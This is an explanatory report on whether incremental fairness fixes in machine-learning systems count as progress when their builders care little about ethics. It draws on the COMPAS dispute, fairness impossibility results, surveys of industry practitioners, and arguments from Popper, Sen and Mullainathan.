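# Are small fairness improvements in machine-learning products worthwhile when the people building them are ambivalent about ethics?

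## What a partial fairness fix is, and what ambivalence about ethics means

Companies and public agencies use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. The software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, and it often treats groups of people differently. A lender's model may turn down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, or an advertising system may show a job ad mostly to people of one race. These differences are called disparities, and researchers in a field called algorithmic fairness have spent a little over a decade measuring them and looking for ways to reduce them.

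An incremental fairness improvement, or partial fix, reduces a measured unfairness in a system but does not remove it, and is made without questioning what the system is for. Practitioners, meaning the engineers, data scientists, designers and managers who build machine-learning products, make these fixes, and many of them have mixed feelings about the ethics of their work. People disagree about whether such fixes are worthwhile. Some hold that any reduction in unfairness is progress. Others reply that a partly fixed system looks acceptable and so stays in use when people ought to resist it. A third view is that each fix should be judged by its consequences.

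### Where disparities come from, and the usual fixes

A model can produce a disparity that nobody intended. Developers train it by adjusting it until its outputs match a set of past cases, so it learns the flaws in those cases too. Its guesses about a group will be poor if few of the cases come from that group. If the cases record years of discriminatory decisions, the model will reproduce that discrimination.

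The target a model is trained to predict can also be flawed. Developers can rarely train a model on the outcome they care about, so they use a proxy, which is something in the records that stands in for it. For example, a court wants to know who will commit a crime, but the records show who was arrested, and arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. Even with good data and a sensible target, the available facts may predict behaviour better in one group than in another, so the model makes more mistakes about the second group.

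The common fixes follow from these causes. A team can collect better data on the group that the model serves badly, or change the model's target to a closer proxy for the outcome of interest. It can also adjust the decision threshold. Most models produce a score, and the threshold is the minimum score for acceptance, so lowering it for one group reduces wrongful rejections in that group.

A firm might stop at a partial fairness fix because a fuller one would reduce profit more. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) tested several threshold rules for lending on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of a lender's maximum possible profit. Requiring that people who would repay qualify at the same rate in every racial group lowered this to 92.8%. Also requiring equal rates across groups for people who would default lowered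 it to 80.2%.

The easiest fix is to drop the sensitive feature, for instance by deleting sex from the data. It is also the weakest, because occupation, working hours and purchases together reveal much of the same information. Practitioners still use it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, describes people who tried to remove bias by simply deleting or ignoring data on sex.

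### A loan example

Suppose two groups each have 500 qualified loan applicants, people who would repay. A lender's model wrongly rejects 150 (30%) in the first group and 100 (20%) in the second. The team then applies a fix that reduces wrongful rejections in the first group to 120 (24%), which narrows the gap from ten percentage points to four.

Thirty qualified people in the first group get loans that the old model would have refused them, and no qualified applicant in the second group has lost one. But a qualified applicant in the first group is still a fifth more likely to be turned away than one in the second, and the lender would have to approve 20 more of them to close the gap. Across both groups, the lender still turns down 220 people who would have repaid. If the team lowered a threshold to make the fix, it has probably also approved some people who will default, which costs the lender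 money and may leave those borrowers worse off than a refusal would have. The fix also doesn't change the interest rate or the reasons people in either group needed loans.

The gap alone is a poor guide to any of this. The lender could have reached the same four points by wrongly rejecting 30 more people in the second group. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

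Whether the fix is an improvement also depends on the baseline, which can be what would happen without the fix or without the system at all. The repaired model wrongly rejects 30 fewer people in the first group than the unrepaired model. But if the human loan officers it replaced rejected only 90 qualified people in that group, the repaired model is still worse for the group than they were.

### Separation, sufficiency and the COMPAS dispute

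The loan example measures fairness by error rates, but a rival measure exists. The two measures were at odds in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts in several parts of the United States use it, and judges in Broward County, Florida, saw its scores when deciding whom to release before trial.

In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 Broward defendants with whether they reoffended over the next two years. It counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had received a low score.

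Northpointe, which made COMPAS, responded that ProPublica had used the wrong measure of fairness. It argued that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that COMPAS did well by that test. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of the black defendants rated higher risk reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants rated higher risk. ProPublica replied that Northpointe was describing how the tool served its customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looks very different to a defendant it has wrongly classed as a future criminal.

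Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, uses the usual names for these two criteria, separation and sufficiency. Separation requires equal error rates across groups, so people who behave alike face the same chance of a mistake. Sufficiency requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group. COMPAS came close to sufficiency but fell far short of separation.

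Both sides had their arithmetic right, but no redesign of the tool could have satisfied both, because the two groups had different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that actually shows the outcome. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Broward data reoffended within two years.

In a sample of 1,000 people from each of two groups with those base rates, 510 would reoffend in the first group and 390 in the second. If a tool catches two-thirds of the reoffenders in each group, and its "high risk" label is right two-thirds of the time in each, it correctly flags 340 people and wrongly flags 170 in the first group. In the second, it correctly flags 260 and wrongly flags 130. The first group gets more wrongful flags because it has more reoffenders, and it also has fewer people who don't reoffend.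 Its wrongful-flag rate is therefore 35% (170 of 490), compared with 21% (130 of 610) in the second group.

Chouldechova puts this in one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

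Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores. The conflict disappears only when the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. A score can nearly satisfy all the conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof covers any way of assigning risk, including human judgment.

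Base rates are measurements, and ProPublica's were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how ProPublica assembled its data. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's charge.

The other complication is that the conflict can be partly avoided. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) separates the score from the yes-or-no recommendation, keeps the score's meaning the same across groups, and sets the recommendations so that their error rates match. The method works on COMPAS, but it moves the conflict from the score to the label, because by Chouldechova's equation "high risk" must then stand for different probabilities in the two groups.

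This is the main reason why nearly every real fix is partial. Green notes that machine-learning models tend to satisfy sufficiency by default, so a team that narrows a gap in error rates will usually give up some sufficiency. Green adds that anti-discrimination law in the United States would generally bar giving up sufficiency to improve another measure. The tradeoff is at least gradual. Benger and Ligett show that when the data reveal group membership, the best available combinations of the two criteria form a convex curve. The first small concession on one criterion therefore brings the largest improvement in the other, which is some encouragement for modest fixes. They also show that full sufficiency may be impossible when the data only partly reveal group membership, which is another reason not to drop the sensitive feature.

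A fix can also be partial because it doesn't address whether the system should be used at all. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, imagines that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. People could still object to COMPAS because detaining someone for a crime they might commit is contentious whatever their race, and adjusting error rates would not answer that objection.

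### Four kinds of ambivalence

In this report, ambivalence about ethics means accepting that fairness matters but giving it low priority, doubting that it is one's job, or pursuing it for another reason, such as legal risk. The report also counts indifference, though strictly an indifferent person doesn't have mixed feelings. The differences are clearest if we imagine four engineers at the lender learning of the ten-point gap.

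One form of ambivalence is indifference, which often comes with a belief that ethics does not apply to the project. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) sat in on meetings at a technology organisation that was promoting responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. When asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage has led such people to equate fairness with race and gender, and so to assume that a project involving neither is exempt. If so, some apparent indifference is a factual mistake, which is easier to change than a lack of concern.

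Another engineer agrees that the gap is bad but doubts that fairness is part of their job, and says the bank's lending department should deal with it. A developer interviewed for *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), a study of AI systems against human trafficking, held that ethical questions belong to whoever applies a technology, since its creator cannot know how others will use it. This argument has some force for a general-purpose tool but much less for a loan model, because its builders know from the start how it will be used.

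A third would like to fix the gap but never gets to it because a product launch comes first. Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness, which is recognising that such issues matter, from attitudes, which show in how much people value them relative to speed or accuracy. Someone who agrees that the issues matter but doesn't prioritise them has high awareness and a weak attitude, a combination the review finds across much of the industry.

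The last engineer promptly closes part of the gap because a regulator has begun asking lenders for these figures. This motive is instrumental, and *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found such motives typical of developers, who approached responsibility more as a matter of money, customer relations or law than of ethics.

People combine these attitudes and move between them. Some who look ambivalent want to act but can't. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, for example, wanted to work closely with the future users of a tool for detecting forced labour, but had neither the money nor the mandate to do so and eventually lost motivation.

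Whether a fix is worth making is a separate question from whether its maker deserves credit. The 30 applicants in the loan example receive the same money whether the engineer acted from conscience or from fear of a fine. One may think less of the engineer who feared a fine and still be glad of the fix. A team that sincerely wants to treat women fairly may also deserve some credit for deleting the column for sex, even if doing so helps nobody.

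Motive can still affect a fix's worth indirectly, through what the team does next. An engineer who acted only because a regulator was asking questions may let the gap widen again once the questions stop, while one who cared might have gone on to address the 20 remaining rejections. These are predictions about how people behave, and they need evidence.

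## How committed practitioners are to fairness

Researchers have mostly studied practitioners' attitudes by asking practitioners about them. The fullest collection of the answers is the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, which covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of responsible AI work in industry. Deng and colleagues started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only studies whose researchers had gathered evidence from people in industry, which excluded tests of fairness algorithms on data alone and research on public agencies alone.

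The field is young, with the two earliest papers dating from 2019 and 49 published in 2024. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore better evidence of what practitioners say about fairness than of how they act on it.

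### Awareness since 2019

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, described people in industry as experienced at building machine-learning systems but relatively new to thinking about fairness. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then ran an anonymous survey that drew 267 usable responses. In the first six interviews, all with product managers, they asked whether the manager's team had ever run into a fairness problem. If a manager said no, they asked whether anything surprising had come up in the team's products, and some managers then realised that they did have an example. These managers had seen a fairness problem without recognising it as one, which is different from recognising it and not caring.

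Holstein and colleagues also met teams that wanted to act but found little research to help them. Most interviewees said their teams saw data collection as the best place to intervene, whereas academics had concentrated on correcting models and treated the training data as fixed. The published methods also typically required each person's race or sex, but companies often had this information only in aggregate.

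Deng and colleagues found the same unfamiliarity across studies from 2019 to 2022. Many developers had not considered fairness relevant to their work until they took part in a study. Privacy was the main exception, because European and Californian laws had already made it a concern for software in general. Practitioners in more recent studies can better explain why fairness and transparency matter, even when neither is part of their job.

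Oldfield and colleagues compared responses to their 2024 survey with those from a 2019 survey. Deng and colleagues report that a larger share of the later respondents considered fairness an important concern in modelling work, which Oldfield and colleagues interpreted as a general move towards prioritising it. They acknowledged that the two surveys differed in design and sampling, so part of the rise may only reflect who answered.

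Vaast (2025) avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, regardless of their own experience with it. But they were describing a change in the attitudes around them, and someone can notice that colleagues talk more about ethics without spending more time on it themselves.

### From lone advocates to routine testing

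In the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many teams did not test their systems for disparities. Those that did usually tested because one developer cared or because a public incident forced them to. Some developers found biases by chance or discussed them informally. Some employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases.

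Studies published since 2023 describe more orderly fairness work. Companies have created posts for responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts, and fairness specialists have set up standing procedures for testing. Some teams now look for bias in the training data while they are still deciding what the model should predict. A few practitioners have performance targets that include documenting how their models were evaluated.

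The people doing this work may care no more about fairness than their predecessors did. A developer whose release process includes a fairness test will run it whether or not they care about the result. The early advocates ran tests when nobody had asked them to, so they were probably more committed than the average employee who runs one today.

The new routines are also far from universal. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, most of them at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Twelve showed awareness of bias in AI systems, but testing for it was usually informal and depended on someone's personal interest. None of the 15 was a machine-learning engineer, so they may not have known of every test that engineers ran. But Deng and colleagues report a similar problem in finance, human resources and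 healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Organisations in those fields often formally require fairness testing but rarely give anyone the support or expertise to do it.

### Whose priorities are low

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and such reports appear from 2019 through 2025. Practitioners describe understaffed teams that must fit their evaluations into schedules set by others. Leaders often push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups struggle most because their survival depends on moving quickly and they seldom have dedicated staff.

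That count is the number of papers that mention the problem, and it does not measure what share of companies have the problem or how severe it is. It also concerns companies' priorities, and an employee may care a great deal about something the employer neglects. A senior data analyst interviewed by McCormack and colleagues explained how this happens in sectors such as finance and insurance. Firms there trade bias off against profit, usually when they choose which features, or facts about a person, a model may use. Analysts present the options, and senior leaders pick one with their financial targets in mind.

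An analyst in that position has noticed the disparity and shown how to reduce it, so the weak commitment is among executives. Executives are practitioners too, so the finding still supports the claim that practitioners are ambivalent, but it is weaker evidence of ambivalence among engineers than it first appears. Six of the 15 interviewees reported a conflict between fairness and profitability. Some had found bias but felt unable to act because they expected resistance or because leaders had dismissed their concerns before.

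Lack of skill can also look like lack of commitment. Deng and colleagues count more than 120 studies in which even people whose job is responsible AI often lack the training to do it well. They cite a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. These practitioners may have been acting in bad faith, or they may have lacked the skill to use the metrics properly.

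Four of the reviewed studies asked practitioners to rank their values, but the results do not settle how committed they are to fairness. Privacy consistently came first, while fairness ranked fairly high in two studies and lower in the other two. In one of the two where it ranked higher, a 2022 study by Jakesch and colleagues, practitioners were inclined to put fairness ahead of performance, while members of the public cared more about safety and privacy. Practitioners' accounts of their actual projects are quite different from these rankings.

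### What 26 practitioners did on their projects

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, December 2025) reports interviews with 26 people whose projects spanned 23 countries. Most worked in teams of 4 to 12. The invitations mentioned experience with AI but not fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about fairness. The interviewers asked what each team did to promote fairness, how it measured fairness, and what happened when fairness competed with other goals.

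| Question | Answer | People (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| What technique did the team use to promote fairness? | None | 11 |
| | Rebalancing or resampling the data | 7 |
| | Tools applied to the model | 2 |
| How did the team measure fairness? | Little or no evaluation | 12 |
| | Ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy | 11 |
| | Explicit fairness metrics | 3 |
| What happened when fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines? | Fairness played no part in the decision | 16 |
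| | Fairness was negotiable | 6 |
| | Fairness was a core value | 4 |

The paper gives conflicting figures for how many people measured fairness. In one count, 16 people relied on ordinary performance measures, 8 did little or no evaluation and 2 used fairness metrics. In both counts, at most 3 of the 26 measured fairness directly.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for a fairness metric because it can hide gaps between groups. Suppose a model is right about 95% of the people in a majority group of 900 and 45% of those in a minority group of 100. Its overall accuracy is 90%. One participant, discussing a Covid-19 dataset, considered a model fair if its accuracy was above 80%, and this model would meet that standard.

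Practitioners can be aware of a fairness problem and still give fairness low priority. An AI engineer in Ecuador knew that a model kept making mistakes about Black people because its American data did not match the local population. The company had its own staff create and label more data to correct the imbalance, but the engineer said the team did not measure fairness because its big concern was performance. This partial fix by an ambivalent team may well have helped the people affected, but the team could not know how much of the gap remained without measuring it.

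Better tools might not have changed the team's priorities. The best-equipped participant, a data science manager in North America, used several fairness metrics, including equal error rates across groups, and software for weighing fairness against accuracy. This manager still said that fairness would lose out unless someone explicitly made it a product requirement, and another participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

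The six people who treated fairness as negotiable still gave it some weight. One would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. Another would deal with performance and the deadline first, then think about fairness and ask the customer for an extension.

The figures may overstate how much practitioners neglect fairness, because some participants worked on wireless communication, optical detection or remote sensing, where a model may never make a decision about a person. Leaving fairness out of such a project is much weaker evidence of someone's attitude than leaving it out of a loan model would be.

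They may also exaggerate commitment. At least two of the four people who called fairness a core value defined it as giving the model balanced or unbiased data. Both said they would extend a deadline for it, which is a real sacrifice. But balanced data does not guarantee equal error rates, so a team could fully honour this commitment and still release a model with a large disparity.

### The strain on people who raise concerns

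*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that appeared online in June 2026, describes the moral fatigue some practitioners feel from arguing for fairness in organisations that reward speed and measurable output. An AI architect described growing tired of raising the subject when every meeting ended with performance targets and deadlines. Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain, because teams expected them to speak for inclusion when few others would. One participant said, "You end up being the conscience in the room."

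This is weak evidence about how common the problem is. Malone-Gawu reports nine interviews, all with people in North America, but lists ten participants in one place and mentions eleven in another. Several were founders or consultants, and the sample included specialists in ethical AI, who have more occasion than most to raise concerns. One participant's team had successfully built ethics checks into its ordinary development cycle.

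The larger body of research suggests the same conclusion, however. Deng and colleagues found many studies in which shortages of time and staff had demotivated people or contributed to burnout. In some, practitioners said that colleagues avoided responsible AI work and chose projects with better resources.

The workplace may therefore cause some of the ambivalence. If the most committed people burn out or move to other projects, those who remain will care less on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. Managers and interviewers will also find it hard to tell an engineer who has given up raising fairness from one who never cared.

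### Differences by country and role

Much of the variation in awareness of AI ethics between countries reflects differences in law. Deng and colleagues found consistently higher awareness among European practitioners, who often traced it to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and so were most aware of privacy and security. Australians tended to cite their government's AI Ethics Principles. Practitioners in the United States and Britain more often first learned about AI ethics through company policy or public debate.

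Workplace traditions matter as well. German practitioners described the influence of works councils, which give employees a say in how a company is run. Norwegian practitioners stressed giving users a voice in design, which has a long history in Norway.

Several studies found that practitioners in Asia were enthusiastic about technical progress and tended to play down responsible AI, often in companies that put innovation first. In a 2023 comparison by Di, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness, but that seems hasty, because wanting to reduce regional inequality is also a concern about fairness. A researcher who asks mainly about race and gender could mistake a different idea of fairness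 for a lack of interest in it.

People in different roles differ mainly in where they think responsibility lies. The technical staff McCormack and colleagues interviewed talked about risks and weaknesses in the system itself. People in jobs such as marketing operations and business development tended to see accountability as the job of outside suppliers or the compliance department. Some departments did not want responsibility for their own AI compliance, which they saw as paperwork that distracted from their main goals.

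Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences by role, seniority or region, and concluded that fairness work is immature across the industry. They may be right, but a sample of 26 people from 23 countries is too small to reveal any but the largest differences.

### Why generative AI makes fairness harder to define

A lender can compare a loan model's error rates between groups because the model produces a yes or a no, and the lender eventually learns whether the people it approved repaid. A chatbot produces open-ended text, often with no correct answer to check it against. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to define a "fair output" because the range of possible outputs is vast and it is often unclear which groups an output affects.

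In the study by Boufaied and colleagues, one participant's team gave a chatbot Christian and Muslim versions of the same query and judged it fair if the results were equal. This is a sensible test, but it covers only the groups and questions that someone thinks to try. The chatbot's behaviour also changed when the team reworded a query, so they tried many wordings and kept those that made it least sensitive to attributes such as religion. This benefits users if the product always uses the chosen wordings, but if users write their own, it mostly improves the team's test results.

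Generative AI also spreads responsibility across companies. A firm that builds a product on another company's model often cannot inspect the model's training data, while the model's developer may not see how the product treats its users. Each can believe, with some reason, that fairness is the other's job. Deng and colleagues mostly reviewed studies of older predictive systems, and they say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI. They also call for research inside laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and stakes may produce different pressures.

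### How far to trust the answers

Almost all of this evidence is self-reported, and people like to sound concerned about fairness. Boufaied and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated their awareness and their efforts. The unflattering answers are therefore more credible, since the 11 people who said their teams used no technique had little reason to make that up. The rise in awareness is more doubtful, because as companies publish more principles and policies, more of their employees learn what they are supposed to say.

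Recruitment probably biases the results in the same direction. Holstein et al. asked their contacts to forward invitations to colleagues, and approached teams whose products had been in the news for bias. Many contacts declined because they feared bad publicity or leaks of trade secrets. People who volunteer to discuss fairness are likely to be more interested in it than those who refuse. Boufaied et al. left the word "fairness" out of their invitations, but still relied mainly on volunteers from LinkedIn.

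Practitioners' accounts could be biased in their own favor and against their employers, because it is more comfortable to tell an interviewer that management left no time for fairness than to admit to not having bothered. Executives could have a similar bias. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, which attributed companies' difficulties largely to published guidelines that don't fit the stages of AI development. Both explanations may be true, but neither blames the people who gave it.

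The samples also contain few people from outside the West. Many of the studies that recorded gender and race reported that white men were over-represented. The reviewers share some of their subjects' blind spots, since all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, and five work at Microsoft.

### The kinds of ambivalence that the evidence supports

The best-supported kind of ambivalence is agreeing that fairness matters but putting other work first, like the engineer at the lender who never addressed the fairness gap because of a launch. People in both large companies and small teams admit to this, even though it reflects badly on them. Interviews cannot show how much of it is personal, because people who lack time for fairness work give much the same account as people who choose not to make time for it.

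There is also good evidence that some practitioners doubt whether fairness is their job, though the evidence is clearer for non-technical staff than for engineers. This doubt could spread as more companies build on models they did not make.

Outright indifference to fairness is rare in the interviews, but few people would admit to it. Nahar and colleagues found the data scientist who saw no responsible AI concerns in a project because they were sitting in on meetings, and more observation of that kind might reveal more indifference. Some apparent indifference is unfamiliarity. One of the 26 practitioners in the December 2025 study had never heard of fairness in this sense before the interview, but could discuss it sensibly by the end.

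Instrumental motives are the hardest to judge. Practitioners often defend fairness work by pointing to profit, reputation or the law, but these may not be their own reasons. Deng and colleagues found that many use such arguments deliberately, to persuade their leaders. An engineer who cares deeply about rejected applicants would make the same case to an executive as one who worries only about a fine.

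## The case that any reduction in unfairness is progress

Many practitioners give fairness a low priority, but some of them make their products somewhat fairer anyway. One view is that these fixes are worth making however little their makers care. In its strongest form, the argument is:

1. Unfair systems are harming people now.
2. With the fix, fewer people suffer this harm.
3. The realistic alternative to the repaired system is the unrepaired system or a biased human.
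4. An outcome that harms fewer people is better, whatever the motives of those who bring it about.
5. The fix is therefore progress.

Someone who accepts the argument can still demand a fuller fix, because it doesn't claim that a partial one is enough. The argument also excludes levelling down, because its second premise is about how many people are harmed, not the size of a gap. In the loan example, the fix gives loans to 30 qualified applicants whom the old model would have refused. Anyone who opposes the fix needs a reason that justifies turning those people away.

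### Popper and Sen on imperfect improvements

The philosopher Karl Popper defended this kind of reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He opposed attempts to rebuild society from a blueprint and proposed "piecemeal social engineering", or limited changes aimed at the most urgent suffering. People who disagree about the ideal society can usually agree that hunger and disease are bad. Limited changes also do less damage if they go wrong, and reformers can more easily see what caused the result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* links this politics to the critical spirit of natural science. Ezeugwu (2020), who considers whether the method would suit Nigeria, adds that it lets a government meet urgent needs with the resources it has.

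Popper's reasons apply to a partial fairness fix only if someone checks the result and corrects it. Most of the teams that Boufaied and colleagues heard about did not measure fairness directly, and such a team cannot learn from its fix. China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies* explains that Popper also wanted reforms to respond to what people wanted. Engineers, however, can choose a fairness metric without asking anyone it affects.

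The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that we can judge one arrangement fairer than another without knowing what a perfectly fair one would be. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) begins with injustices that people could agree to remove, such as slavery or a lack of medical care, whereas many theories of justice, including John Rawls's, begin by describing ideal institutions. Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, reports Sen's analogy that we can judge a particular Picasso worse than a particular Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture would be. Sen also holds, as Valentini notes in a critique of the theory, that knowing the ideal would not be enough to rank the alternatives, because two arrangements can fall short of it in different ways.

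Being able to recognise progress without reference to a perfect system is useful in algorithmic fairness, because a system that satisfies every criterion is usually impossible.

But Sen's argument covers fewer cases than its supporters might hope. Sen says that knowing Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with McKinley. But according to a review in La Vie des idées, mountains can be compared by height, a simple, well-known standard, whereas justice has no such standard. Sen accepts that several principles of justice can survive scrutiny. His example is three children who want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. Sen thinks there may be no conclusive way to choose between them, just as we may not be able to tell from justice alone whether a top tax rate of 40% is better than 41%.

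Some fairness fixes are as hard to rank as the children's claims in Sen's example. Equalising COMPAS's error rates by making "high risk" mean different things for black and white defendants is better on one principle and worse on another. But a fix that gives loans to 30 qualified people at nobody's expense is better on any reasonable principle. Sen therefore gives good reason to think that some reductions in a measured unfairness are progress, but not that all of them are.

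Another objection comes from *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, which points out that a society might become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for the next. Comparing today's options does not tell us whether to accept that sacrifice, so we need some idea of our long-term goal. Fairness fixes raise a milder version of this problem if they help today's applicants but make a better system less likely later.

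### Whether bias is easier to find in algorithms

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan compares two studies he co-wrote. For the first, published in 2004, the researchers randomly gave distinctively black names to half of the fictitious résumés they sent to employers. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks. The study took months and revealed discrimination on average, but not which firms were at fault.

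The second study, from 2019, examined an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The researchers could simply feed it patients' data and compare the results by race. The algorithm used health spending to estimate how sick patients were, but the United States spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, so it underestimated how sick black patients were. Removing this bias would more than double the number of black patients who receive extra help. The researchers and the manufacturer, which had not meant to discriminate, each built a prototype that would remove it. Mullainathan knew of no comparable remedy for hiring managers, since training against unconscious bias has modest effects at best.

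*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2019) makes the legal version of this argument. Proving that a person discriminated requires working out why they made a decision, and they may lie about their reasons or not know them. An investigator with access to an algorithm can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the decision changes. They can also examine what the developers chose to predict and which data they used, which helps to show whether a gap between groups comes from those choices or from disadvantages that arose elsewhere, such as poor schools.

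Kleinberg and colleagues also show how an algorithm could correct for human prejudice. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for black students than their later college grades justify. An algorithm can detect this pattern and adjust its predictions only if its data include the students' race.

These advantages depend on access and records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store their training data and the other parts of their systems. They warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Mullainathan also called for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and wrote that "proper regulation" did not yet exist.

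The first premise, that unfair systems are harming people now, is nevertheless sound. Newer technology has not removed the problem. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* (2025) describes a large randomised experiment that found gender and racial bias in five leading language models when they screened job applicants. But a team will not fix bias it never looks for, however easy that bias is to find and fix. Outside academics discovered the bias in the health algorithm, and interviews with practitioners suggest that many companies rarely test for such problems.

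### How cheap a fix can be

Teams with little interest in fairness are most likely to make fixes that take little effort, so it matters whether easy fixes work. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the simplest one, which is to leave the model unchanged and set a different decision threshold for each group. Hundreds of papers since 2016 had claimed to improve on this method, some by altering the training data and others the training process.

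Cruz and Hardt argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair to the simple threshold method. A new method might look better only because it started with a more accurate model. It might also make error rates only roughly equal, while researchers held the threshold method to exact equality, which lowers accuracy more. To correct for the first problem, Cruz and Hardt took each model trained for fairness and reset its thresholds to maximise accuracy alone, a step they call "unprocessing", to measure how good the underlying model is. To correct for the second, they worked out how to set thresholds that leave a gap in error rates of any chosen size.

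Researchers trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US Census Bureau's household survey, to predict outcomes such as income or employment. In every case, adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate underlying model matched or beat all the other methods at every level of disparity.

This supports the view that any reduction is progress, because an engineer with no special interest in fairness can use the best available method without learning a new way to train models. Cruz and Hardt have released free software for it. Training a model with one of the more elaborate methods took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

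Cruz and Hardt's work also supports partial fixes in a less obvious way. Making error rates exactly equal can require a system to decide some cases at random, and can make it less accurate than it could be for every group but one. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five percentage points removes the need for random decisions. A small gap may therefore be better than exact equality.

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, not images or text, and looked only at error rates. Setting a different threshold for each group also requires data on group membership and may be illegal in the United States. A fix made in one afternoon is also easy to undo, which is a risk if the team never cared about it.

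Adjusting a model's threshold also cannot fix a badly chosen target. Equal error rates in predicting arrests may not make a model any fairer about crime. In a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that developers measure accuracy against whatever outcome they chose to predict, so a fix that appears to reduce accuracy may improve the decisions people care about. Cofone adds that the supposed tradeoff is convenient for those who want to resist fairness measures. The argument is persuasive when the target is flawed, as in the health algorithm, but when the target is sound, some fixes will actually reduce accuracy.

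In hiring, it can be difficult to tell whether a fix has helped. Fortune (2019) reported on a study, led by the computer scientist Manish Raghavan, of 19 companies that sell hiring software. Vendors said their customers were becoming more diverse. Raghavan replied that recommending more people does not guarantee recommending the right ones. The second premise is therefore plausible for many fixes, but a smaller gap does not establish it.

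### Whether people would do better

Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) divided the debate into "bias-fixers", who want to repair algorithms, and "bias-blockers", who think AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions. Fixers often reply that blocking an algorithm returns the decision to people who may be worse. Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, applies this to a hiring algorithm at Amazon that learned from the company's past hiring and was biased against women. The bias came from the people who had made those hiring decisions, so Logg compares blaming the algorithm to blaming a mirror for showing a bruise. Scrapping the algorithm left those people in charge of hiring.

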